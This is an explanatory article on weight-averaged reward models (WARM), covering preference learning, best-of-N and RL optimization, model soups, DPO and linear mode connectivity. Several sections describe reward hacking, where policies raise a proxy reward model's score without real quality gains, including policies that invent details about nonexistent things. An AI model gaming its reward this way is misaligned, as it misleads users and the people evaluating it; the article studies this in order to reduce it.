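# Weight-averaged reward models: merging several reward models into one

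## What is a reward model, and what goes wrong when it is optimized?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that predicts how highly a human would rate the answer. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants and other language models because training requires far more judgments than people can supply. Labellers compare tens of thousands of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then replace human judgments during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

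A reward model's scores are only predictions, and a language model trained against them for long enough tends to produce answers that score well without being good. In *WARM* (Weight Averaged Reward Models, 2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed training several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaging their weights into one model as a remedy. Whether averaging helps depends on how a single reward model learns and fails.

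### Learning from comparisons

Labellers usually see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, rather than scoring each answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up a preference pair. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers Reddit posts with two candidate summaries each, and released more than 64,000 of the resulting comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A language model can also do the labelling, as one did in the WARM experiments.

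The reward model starts as an ordinary language model, usually one already trained to follow instructions. Developers replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls these networks discriminative reward models and distinguishes them from generative ones, which write out a verdict in words. WARM concerns the discriminative kind.

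The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The probability that a labeller prefers y⁺ is then

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

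loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose a reward model scores one answer 3 and the other 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the first answer 88% of the time. If the labeller chooses the first answer, the loss is 0.13. If the labeller chooses the second, the loss is 2.13, and training corrects the score difference about seven times as strongly. A mistaken label therefore distorts the model more when the pair is easy to judge than when the two answers are close.

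The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers usually shift the scores afterwards so that some reference set of answers averages zero.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict labellers' choices by splitting their labellers into five groups and training models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Both rates are well above chance, but the models still gave the higher score to the response the labeller rejected in more than a quarter of pairs.

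### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N. The policy (the language model that produces the answers) generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

y* = the answer with the largest r(x, y) among y₁, …, y_N.

No weights change. The selection still shifts which answers come out, and the usual yardstick for the size of that shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With π₀ for the original policy and π for the new one, it is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers drawn from π, and it equals zero when the two policies are identical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an explainer on the mathematics of best-of-N, treats this number as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-N the standard approximation, with natural logarithms, is

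KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-4 comes to 0.64 and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. Reaching 10 takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, which is why best-of-N experiments rarely go further.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers state it as an equality. Their counterexample to the equality is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N increases, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is a good approximation when the policy is very unlikely to generate the same answer twice among the N samples, which is a safer assumption for paragraphs of text than for one-word replies.

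The second use, reinforcement learning, does change the policy's weights. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) nudges the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The coefficient β sets how strongly to penalize drift. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write a certain answer as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

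Beirami and colleagues also give the exact solution to this trade-off, a policy that multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to other answers, even if the reward model gave that point in error.

### The rise and fall

Stiennon and colleagues optimized several policies against one reward model to different degrees, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labellers liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The stage at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

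Tracing that curve in detail takes an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced those judgments with the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the truth. Most later tests, including those of merged reward models, derive from this design. The "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. On 90% of those pairs, they trained much smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model, but never trained the policy on those scores. Later papers call the score of a larger model kept aside in this way the gold reward or the control reward.

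The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gold = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and past d = a/b the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training pairs gave better gold scores, but proxies of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs.

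"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. The paper warns that this result may depend heavily on its training settings. It also found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so comparing KL values between the two methods is not very informative.

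A gold model is only a stand-in for human preferences, so the design leaves out any difference between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models tend to resemble one another, which may make the synthetic setting unlike the real one. The design has still remained useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest achievable gold score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Extra labels therefore bring steeply diminishing returns, which is a reason to look for ways to get more from existing labels.

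The fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do harm when they favour the kind of answer that optimization selects for. Sometimes quality stalls instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the gold reward levelled off while the proxy score kept rising, and that 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain came with no gain in gold reward. One of their proxies gave high scores to confident specifics, and in at least 97% of test questions, the policies trained on it invented details about things that do not exist.

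### Unfamiliar answers and wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues designed WARM to address two causes of overoptimization. One is distribution shift, the difference between the answers a reward model learned from and those it must later score. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy that exploits this will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues showed a bias towards length. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, their larger model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Accuracy on held-out training pairs does little to reveal such problems, because those pairs come from the old distribution. Reinforcement learning makes the shift worse, since each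 policy update moves the answers further from that distribution.

Label noise means preference labels that mark the worse answer as better. Labellers get tired, misread a question or fall back on surface features such as bullet points and politeness. The figure that papers most often cite comes from InstructGPT in 2022, where two training labellers agreed on the better answer 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who reported the figure, considered it "quite high", but Ramé and colleagues cite it as low.

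If one answer in each pair really is better and labellers err independently at the same rate, agreement of 72.6% implies that about 16% of the labels are wrong. Some of the disagreement will also come from differences in taste rather than errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put human agreement at 60% to 75% and simulated it by reversing 25% of the labels in a version of the gold-model test. On the same assumptions, a 25% error rate corresponds to 62.5% agreement, near the bottom of their range, which makes the test rather severe.

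The two causes probably do not contribute equally to the fall. Gao and colleagues worked through the case in which the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting high scores then partly selects for favorable noise, so only a fraction of each point gained is real. That fraction is the variance of the quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise, or one half if the two variances are equal. Under these assumptions, more optimization never lowers the true quality. They therefore attribute most of the decline they observed to answers outside the training distribution. However, their gold labels contained no random errors, so their curves cannot show how much wrong labels worsen the decline.

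Before anyone merged reward models by their weights, a common remedy was the prediction ensemble, in which M separately trained reward models score the same answer and the reward is their mean score. Coste and colleagues also tried using the lowest score as the reward, and subtracting a penalty from the mean when the models disagree.

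## How are several reward models merged into one?

Where a prediction ensemble averages scores, WARM, which Ramé and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, averages weights:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M.

Here φᵢ lists all the weights of model i, in the same order for every model. If a connection has the weight 0.30 in one model, 0.33 in another and 0.36 in a third, it has the weight 0.33 in the merged model. The merged model has the same architecture and size as each member and outputs one score per answer. Merging takes no data or further training, and developers no longer need the members afterwards.

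The work lies in producing members whose average is worth having. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it to follow instructions.
2. Swap in the single-number output layer, called the scoring head, and train only this head.
3. Make M copies and fine-tune all the weights of each copy on the same preference pairs, with slightly different settings for each.
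4. Average the M sets of weights.

The reward models must all be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Two networks with this shared start usually have linear mode connectivity, meaning that any weighted average of their weights also gives a working network. Networks trained separately from scratch usually lack this property.

### Training the scoring head first

The scoring head is the only part of a new reward model that isn't pretrained. If it starts with random values, the first scores are meaningless, and training changes the layers below to suit an arbitrary head. Step 2 avoids this by training the head alone while the rest of the network stays frozen, a method called linear probing.

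Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed how fine-tuning distorts features in a simple network f(x) = vᵀBx, where B turns an input into features and v is the head. The training signal for B is a sum over the training inputs, so it changes how B treats only the directions in which those inputs vary. The head then adapts to the altered features and no longer fits the unaltered ones. As a result, accuracy stays high on familiar inputs but drops on unfamiliar ones.

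Image classifiers behaved the same way. Across ten datasets with a distribution shift, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than a probed head on familiar images (85% versus 83%) but less accurate on shifted ones (59% versus 66%). Probing first and then fine-tuning everything gained about 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted images and 1 point on the familiar ones. It also moved the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

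That last result matters most for merging, because models that move less from a common start stay closer together. WARM gives every run the same probed head, even where the layers beneath it start out different. Sharing the head makes sense because an average of image classifiers can do worse than its members if their heads start from different values, as Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

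The evidence that the shared head must also be probed is weaker. In the same 2022 experiments, a shared random head worked too. Probing raised mean accuracy over five image benchmarks from 67.1% to 68.0% for a 60-model average, and by about as much for a single model, from 64.6% to 65.6%. So probing improved the models but didn't clearly make them easier to average.

### Making the models differ

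Averaging identical models would achieve nothing. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues expressed the need for variety in a formula for the expected squared error of an average of M models:

error ≈ bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance + a distance term.

The bias is the error that remains in the mean prediction over many training runs. The variance measures how much single runs vary around that mean, and the covariance measures how much two runs deviate from it in the same direction. The distance term grows as the members' weights get farther from their average.

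Suppose the variance is 1 and M is 6. Averaging reduces the variance to 0.83 if the covariance is 0.8, and to 0.5 if the covariance is 0.4. Averaging therefore helps more when the models are less similar, but making them less similar also increases the distance term, and at some point the average stops working. Changing M does not reduce the bias. The formula assumes squared error, not the loss that reward models use, so it is a guide to the trade-off and cannot predict results for WARM.

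Ramé and colleagues varied the reward-model runs in four ways:

- **Data order.** Each run sees the same preference pairs in a different sequence.
- **Learning rate**, the size of each correction to the weights: 1e-5, 4e-5 or 1e-4.
- **Dropout**, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random at each step: 0.05 or 0.1.
- **Starting checkpoint.** Runs start from versions of the network saved at different points of the instruction tuning.

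The ranges are deliberately narrow because, in the 2022 image experiments, averaging models trained with extreme settings sometimes produced a model worse than the individual models.

The new element is the varied starting points. Ramé and colleagues named the technique Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because the paths spread from one pretrained model to several checkpoints and meet again in the average. They ran instruction tuning for 12,000 steps and started reward-model training from the checkpoints at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. Much earlier checkpoints would have made the reward models considerably less accurate.

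Baklava simplifies a method from *Model Ratatouille* (2022), which fine-tunes copies of a pretrained model on various auxiliary tasks, then fine-tunes each copy on the target task and averages their weights. Baklava avoids the auxiliary tasks and the extra training because it only requires saving the model a few times during a run that has to happen anyway.

Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run takes even less compute. Ramé and colleagues tried this with checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000, and the average was less accurate than averages of separate runs. They attribute this to a poor trade-off between accuracy and variety, since early checkpoints are not yet good enough and late ones are nearly the same model. The image experiments had given the same result when comparing averages drawn from 60 separate runs with averages drawn from 60 checkpoints of one good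 run. The two performed equally well at first, but the advantage of separate runs gradually grew as more models were averaged. Baklava avoids this problem because its checkpoints come from the stage before reward training, and each then goes through its own full reward-model run.

### The experimental setup

The main WARM experiments are all on one task, summarizing Reddit posts, and use the TL;DR data that Stiennon and colleagues released. The models are from Google's PaLM family, in which XXS is smaller than XS and L is much larger than both.

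| Part | Model or data |
|---|---|
| Training pairs | Summaries of 123,000 posts by variants of GPT-3, with about 5% of the data held out for validation |
| Labeller | PaLM-L, prompted to reason step by step before choosing |
| Reward models | PaLM-XXS, each trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 |
| Out-of-distribution test | 92,000 pairs of summaries by several PaLM-XS policies |
| Control reward model | PaLM-XS, 80.1% accurate on the out-of-distribution pairs |
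| Policies for reinforcement learning | PaLM-XS |
| Policies for best-of-N | A PaLM model (N up to 8) and a T5 model (N up to 1,000) |

The texts in the out-of-distribution pairs come from a different source than those in the training pairs. Ramé and colleagues sampled them from several PaLM-XS policies at high temperature, which makes the output more varied. Some of these policies had only been pretrained, others had also been instruction-tuned, and others had gone through RLHF as well. To test the effect of label noise, Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels of 25% of the training pairs, the same rate that Coste and colleagues used.

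PaLM-L, rather than people, made all the preference judgments in these experiments. Ramé and colleagues gave it each pair of summaries in both orders to cancel any preference for the one shown first. They cite earlier work in which such labels agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another. They also used PaLM-L to compare the finished policies, and call its judgments the oracle preference. A high win rate on that measure therefore means that a policy does well according to the same model that labelled the reward models' training data, but people might not agree.

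The control reward model is a second measure. It is larger than the reward models under test and was pretrained differently, so it is less likely to share their mistakes. Unlike the gold model of Gao and colleagues, it did not produce the training labels. PaLM-L produced them, and the control model's preferences differ from PaLM-L's labels on about a fifth of the out-of-distribution pairs. Using different models for labeling and evaluation is closer to practice, but it makes small differences in control reward harder to interpret.

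### Choosing which models to average

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models on clean labels and ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs. "WARM with M = 6" averages the weights of the six best models. The two best models also serve as the single-model baselines, and the ensemble of two combines their scores.

To check this rule, they added the ten models to the average in other orders: worst first, at random, and at random after the best one. Going from best to worst was reliable, but the order made little difference to accuracy, which was between roughly 75% and 77% for all the averages. A higher-ranked model was also not always more useful. In one best-of-N test, the second-ranked model picked better summaries than the first.

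Ramé and colleagues ranked the models on the same pairs they then used to report accuracy, so they selected models using the test data. Luck alone probably added little to the reported accuracy. With 92,000 independent pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 76% is about 0.14 percentage points, and picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good models would typically add about 0.2 points.

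A more serious concern is that the ranking relied on labelled examples of the kind of text the reward models would later score. The test pairs came from PaLM-XS policies, some already trained with RLHF, and the reinforcement learning experiments then trained PaLM-XS policies. Most developers have no such set when they choose their reward models and would have to rank them on held-out training pairs, which are a poorer guide to performance on unfamiliar text. The comparison with single models is still fair because the baselines came from the same ranking, but the results for WARM as a whole may be somewhat better than a developer without such data would get.

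### Model soups

The idea of averaging separately fine-tuned models came from image recognition. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of those versions instead, and described two main recipes.

A uniform soup averages every model. A greedy soup starts with the best model on the held-out data and works down the ranking, adding each model only if the new average is at least as accurate as the previous one. A greedy soup is therefore at least as accurate as the best single model on the held-out data.

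The greedy soup scored higher than the uniform soup on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification. Among 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, the best scored 80.38%. The uniform soup scored 79.97%, and a greedy soup of five models scored 81.03%. A few bad models had lowered the uniform soup's score. Wortsman and colleagues traced such failures mainly to high learning rates, which move a model's weights too far from those of the others.

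Their main result came from 58 versions of a much larger network, ViT-G. The greedy soup kept 14 of them and reached 90.94%, just above the previous record of 90.88%. The best single version, chosen on held-out data, scored 90.72%. Gains on text were smaller. On two of four text classification tasks, the greedy soup of BERT models was no better than the best single BERT.

WARM ranks the models, as the greedy soup does, but then averages the top M without testing each addition, as in the uniform soup. Ramé and colleagues suspect that a greedy procedure would do better. Wortsman and colleagues were also stricter with their data. They set aside about 2% of ImageNet's training images for choosing the members, so the test images played no part in the choice.

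### Averaging policies instead

Two related methods have similar names and share WARM's first author, but they average policies rather than reward models. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) starts with several reward models, such as one that scores a summary's completeness and one that scores its factual accuracy. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy against each, then takes a weighted average of the policies. Users can choose the proportions afterwards without any new training. In the summarization tests, varying the proportions of two policies gave trade-offs similar to those from retraining a policy for each mixture of the two rewards. The method is meant to serve people who want different things. If one of the reward models is wrong, the policy trained on it learns the error.

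WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies), which Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, tested on Google's Gemma 7B, takes a single reward model as given and averages policies at three points:

- During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty measures drift not from the fixed starting point but from a moving average of the policy's own weights, which shifts 1% of the way towards the current policy at each step.
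- Several policies trained in this way are then merged by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between their weights where WARM follows a straight line.
- The merged policy is finally averaged with the starting model, which gives up some reward in exchange for a smaller KL divergence.

The result can serve as the start of another round. WARP aims for more reward at a given KL divergence. It needs several reinforcement learning runs per round, whereas WARM trains several reward models but only one policy. Developers could combine the two methods by using a merged reward model to supply the scores for WARP.

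### The link to direct preference optimization

The distinction between reward models and policies breaks down for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO the policy's own probabilities supply the score:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the policy before training. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. The DPO loss that Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, write out is the ordinary reward-model loss, with this r in place of the scoring head's output.

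A DPO policy is also a reward model, so averaging the weights of several DPO policies averages the weights of several reward models. Ramé and colleagues called the two kinds of averaging theoretically equivalent and proposed averaging DPO policies as a research direction. The equivalence applies only to the weights. WARM produces a reward model that a policy is then optimized against, while an average of DPO policies generates the answers itself, so evidence that one resists overoptimization does not necessarily apply to the other.

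*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings at each of the reward-model, instruction-tuning and DPO stages. The developers of the Polish language model Bielik compared several ways of merging three models from different phases of one training run with a DPO variant, and *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a plain average with equal weights worked best.

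Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, came closer to testing the idea against label noise. They trained a policy of 3 billion parameters in three rounds of DPO with 10% of the labels reversed. Normally, the policy from one round becomes π_ref for the next and passes on its errors. Trained this way, the policy won 61.5% of comparisons with the initial model after the second round and 59.7% after the third. Using an equal average of all earlier policies as π_ref raised the third-round figure to 63.7%, and learning the proportions from the preference data raised it to 68.4%. The experiment supports averaging against noise, but it does not test WARM's recipe of separate runs, because the averaged model served only as the reference and its members came from successive rounds of one process.

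DPO may suit merging better than other kinds of fine-tuning. Sasaki and Sato trained small GPT-2 models on two preference datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and measured how much the weight changes from one task interfere with the other. Interference was 11 to 35 times smaller with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the effects of words shared by the preferred and rejected answers canceling out, so that each pair changes only a small part of the network. But WARM's members all learn the same task from the same pairs, so interference between tasks is not the main obstacle to merging them.

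## Why can the weights be averaged without breaking the network?

Averaging the weights of two good neural networks normally gives a network that does not work. A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show why. Each unit applies the function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x).

When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. When x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which the minus sign turns back into x. The network therefore returns its input unchanged.

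Now swap the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them. This only changes the order of the terms, so the swapped network also returns x. But averaging the two networks weight by weight turns every weight into zero:

| Network | Unit 1, weight in | Unit 1, weight out | Unit 2, weight in | Unit 2, weight out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
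| Swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prediction ensemble of the same two networks would still output x, because it averages their outputs, which do not depend on the order of the hidden units.

Reordering the hidden units of a layer never changes what the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and layers in language models have thousands of units. Two networks that share no training history will almost certainly have similar features in different positions, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features.

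Transformers, the networks behind language models, have even more equivalent versions, as Li and Shen (2026) explain in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For example, the product of two weight matrices determines which words an attention head attends to. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the product unchanged, so a head can have infinitely many equivalent sets of weights.

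Copies of one network start without this problem, because unit 1 in one copy corresponds to unit 1 in the other. Suppose fine-tuning changes the incoming weights of the small network from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.9 in one copy, and to 0.9 and −1.1 in another. Averaging the copies gives 1 and −1 again, so the merged network works. WARM works only if its reward models keep this correspondence through 10,000 steps of training.

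### Measuring the barrier

The usual test is to walk along the straight line between two sets of weights and check the network at each point:

φ_λ = (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1.

At λ = ½ this is the plain average. With L for the error or the loss, the error barrier is the largest amount by which a network on the line does worse than the two ends would suggest:

barrier = the maximum over λ of L(φ_λ) − [(1 − λ)L(φ₁) + λL(φ₂)].

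If both ends of the line have an error of 9% and its worst point has an error of 30%, the barrier is 21 percentage points. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. A region of weights in which the error stays low along such lines is called a basin.

Ramé and colleagues state the condition for reward models in terms of pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer scores at least as high as the rejected one:

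Acc(φ_λ) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(φ₁) + λAcc(φ₂).

If two reward models are 75% and 77% accurate, an equal average of their weights needs to produce a model that is at least 76% accurate. The reward models that Ramé and colleagues tested met this condition on the out-of-distribution pairs.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. In the small network above, the output at point λ on the line between the original and the swapped version is (1 − 2λ)²x. A quarter of the way along, the output is x/4, which still ranks all inputs correctly. Best-of-N would therefore give the same results, but reinforcement learning would not, because dividing every reward by four has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by four. A merged reward model can pass the accuracy test and still need a different β.

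A test on pairs of models also does not guarantee that an average of six will work. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) plotted the loss on planes through three fine-tuned text classifiers and found a small barrier in the middle even when they were of the same kind. In direct tests of WARM, which are more useful evidence here, averages of up to ten reward models stayed about as accurate as averages of two.

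### How much training two networks must share

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies of each, and trained both copies to the end with the images in different orders and with different random alterations. The researchers measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the finished copies' weights, and counted an error barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

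With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights. The error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a very small one that recognizes handwritten digits. Sharing starting weights is therefore not enough to make averaging work, even though it puts the hidden units in the same order.

The barrier shrank as k increased. It disappeared when the copies separated after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, two networks for small images. For two larger networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, it disappeared when they separated after 16% and 20%. Frankle and colleagues tested whether the barrier shrank because copies that separate later have less time to drift apart. They gave every VGG-16 and ResNet-20 copy a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers were the same as before.

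Networks are extremely sensitive to small changes early in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all the randomness from training, so that two copies of a network would end up identical unless something disturbed one of them. Changing a single weight early in training made the copies diverge and produced a barrier between them, but the same change later in training did not.

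Pretraining takes a network past this phase before it is copied. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained networks on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings, starting some from ImageNet pretraining and others from scratch. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some points on the line between them performed slightly better than either network. Two networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

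The fine-tuned networks also ended up closer together, as the distances between their weights show:

| Task | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Distance alone does not determine whether a barrier appears. On the X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were only about a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, but they had a barrier and the fine-tuned ones did not. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier height are correlated in some settings but not in general.

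The same experiments suggest why Baklava, the use of different starting checkpoints in WARM, can work. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that a network enters its final basin at some point during pretraining, and that fine-tuning can start from any later checkpoint. Baklava's checkpoints all come from after pretraining.

### What changes with large language models

Averaging larger models still requires a shared training history. Li and Shen averaged separately pretrained language models of the same size and architecture from the Pythia family. The barrier in the loss was 9.9 for models with 14 million parameters and 4.6 for models with 1 billion. A barrier of 4.6 means that at the worst point on the line between the original models' weights, the network typically gives the correct next word about a hundredth of the probability that the originals do.

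Much of this barrier arises because a network's weights can be arranged in many equivalent ways, so rearranging them before averaging can reduce it. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced methods for reordering the units of one network to match those of another. These methods removed the barrier between separately trained ResNet image classifiers, but failed on networks with narrow layers. Reordering is too limited for transformers, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) proposed also using their other symmetries.

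Li and Shen found that matching the weights of two Pythia models as closely as possible did not help at 1 billion parameters, where the loss barrier was 4.75. They then used gradient descent to search for equivalent versions of both models that gave a low loss along the line between them. This reduced the barrier to 0.23 at 1 billion parameters and to 0.18 at 160 million. At nearly 7 billion parameters, the barrier stayed low for Pythia but was much higher for OLMo, another family of language models, so success depends on more than model size.

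This kind of alignment could eventually let developers merge reward models from different pretraining runs, which are likely to have more varied errors. But it would require identical architectures and an extra round of optimization, and Li and Shen tested it only on next-word prediction and image classification. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists shared early training and this kind of alignment as the two settings in which researchers commonly see linear mode connectivity, and WARM relies entirely on shared training.

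Larger models seem to tolerate changes to their weights better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of several models and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Performance hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. That level was higher for larger models. This is encouraging for merging, but the direction from one fine-tuned model to another is not random, and Chen and colleagues also found directions in which a very small step destroyed all the abilities they tested. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data moved the weights in a direction that harmed performance about as little as a random one, while fine-tuning on a different kind of data moved them in a more harmful direction. They did not test reward-model training,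 which gives the network a new task as well as new data.

More pretraining does not reliably make models easier to merge. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but that additional pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that a long shared training history and a large number of parameters make it plausible that fine-tuned language models can be averaged, but do not guarantee that any given set will merge safely.

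### Fine-tuned models that end up apart

Juneja and colleagues found the clearest exceptions among text classifiers. They examined 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer, yet they fell into two groups, one of 88 models and one of 12. Models within a group were well connected, but there were barriers between the groups.

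The two groups had learned different rules. A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words, a shortcut that fails on a pair such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". On ordinary test sentences, the larger group was 84.4% accurate and the smaller group 83.9%. On sentences designed to defeat this shortcut, the larger group was 30.1% accurate and the smaller group 9.6%.

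Differences in the order of the units do not explain these barriers. Juneja and colleagues applied the *Git Re-Basin* matching method to their models and found the units already in matching positions, although they could not rule out a better arrangement. Longer training did not reliably bring the groups together. In a second task, recognizing questions with the same meaning, models near the boundary between two groups sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those in the middle of a group moved further towards its centre.

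Models do not always form separate groups. RoBERTa models, which have the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, formed no clear groups on MNLI, although the barriers between individual models were about as high as for BERT. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only 1 of 48 BERT models was separate from the rest.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) proposed a general explanation in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unaffected. A model that recognizes animals by their shape is mechanistically different from one that relies on the background, because changing the background affects only the second model's predictions. They conjectured that if two trained models have a barrier between them that no rearrangement of the weights can remove, the models must be mechanistically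 different. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and tested it experimentally on larger ones.

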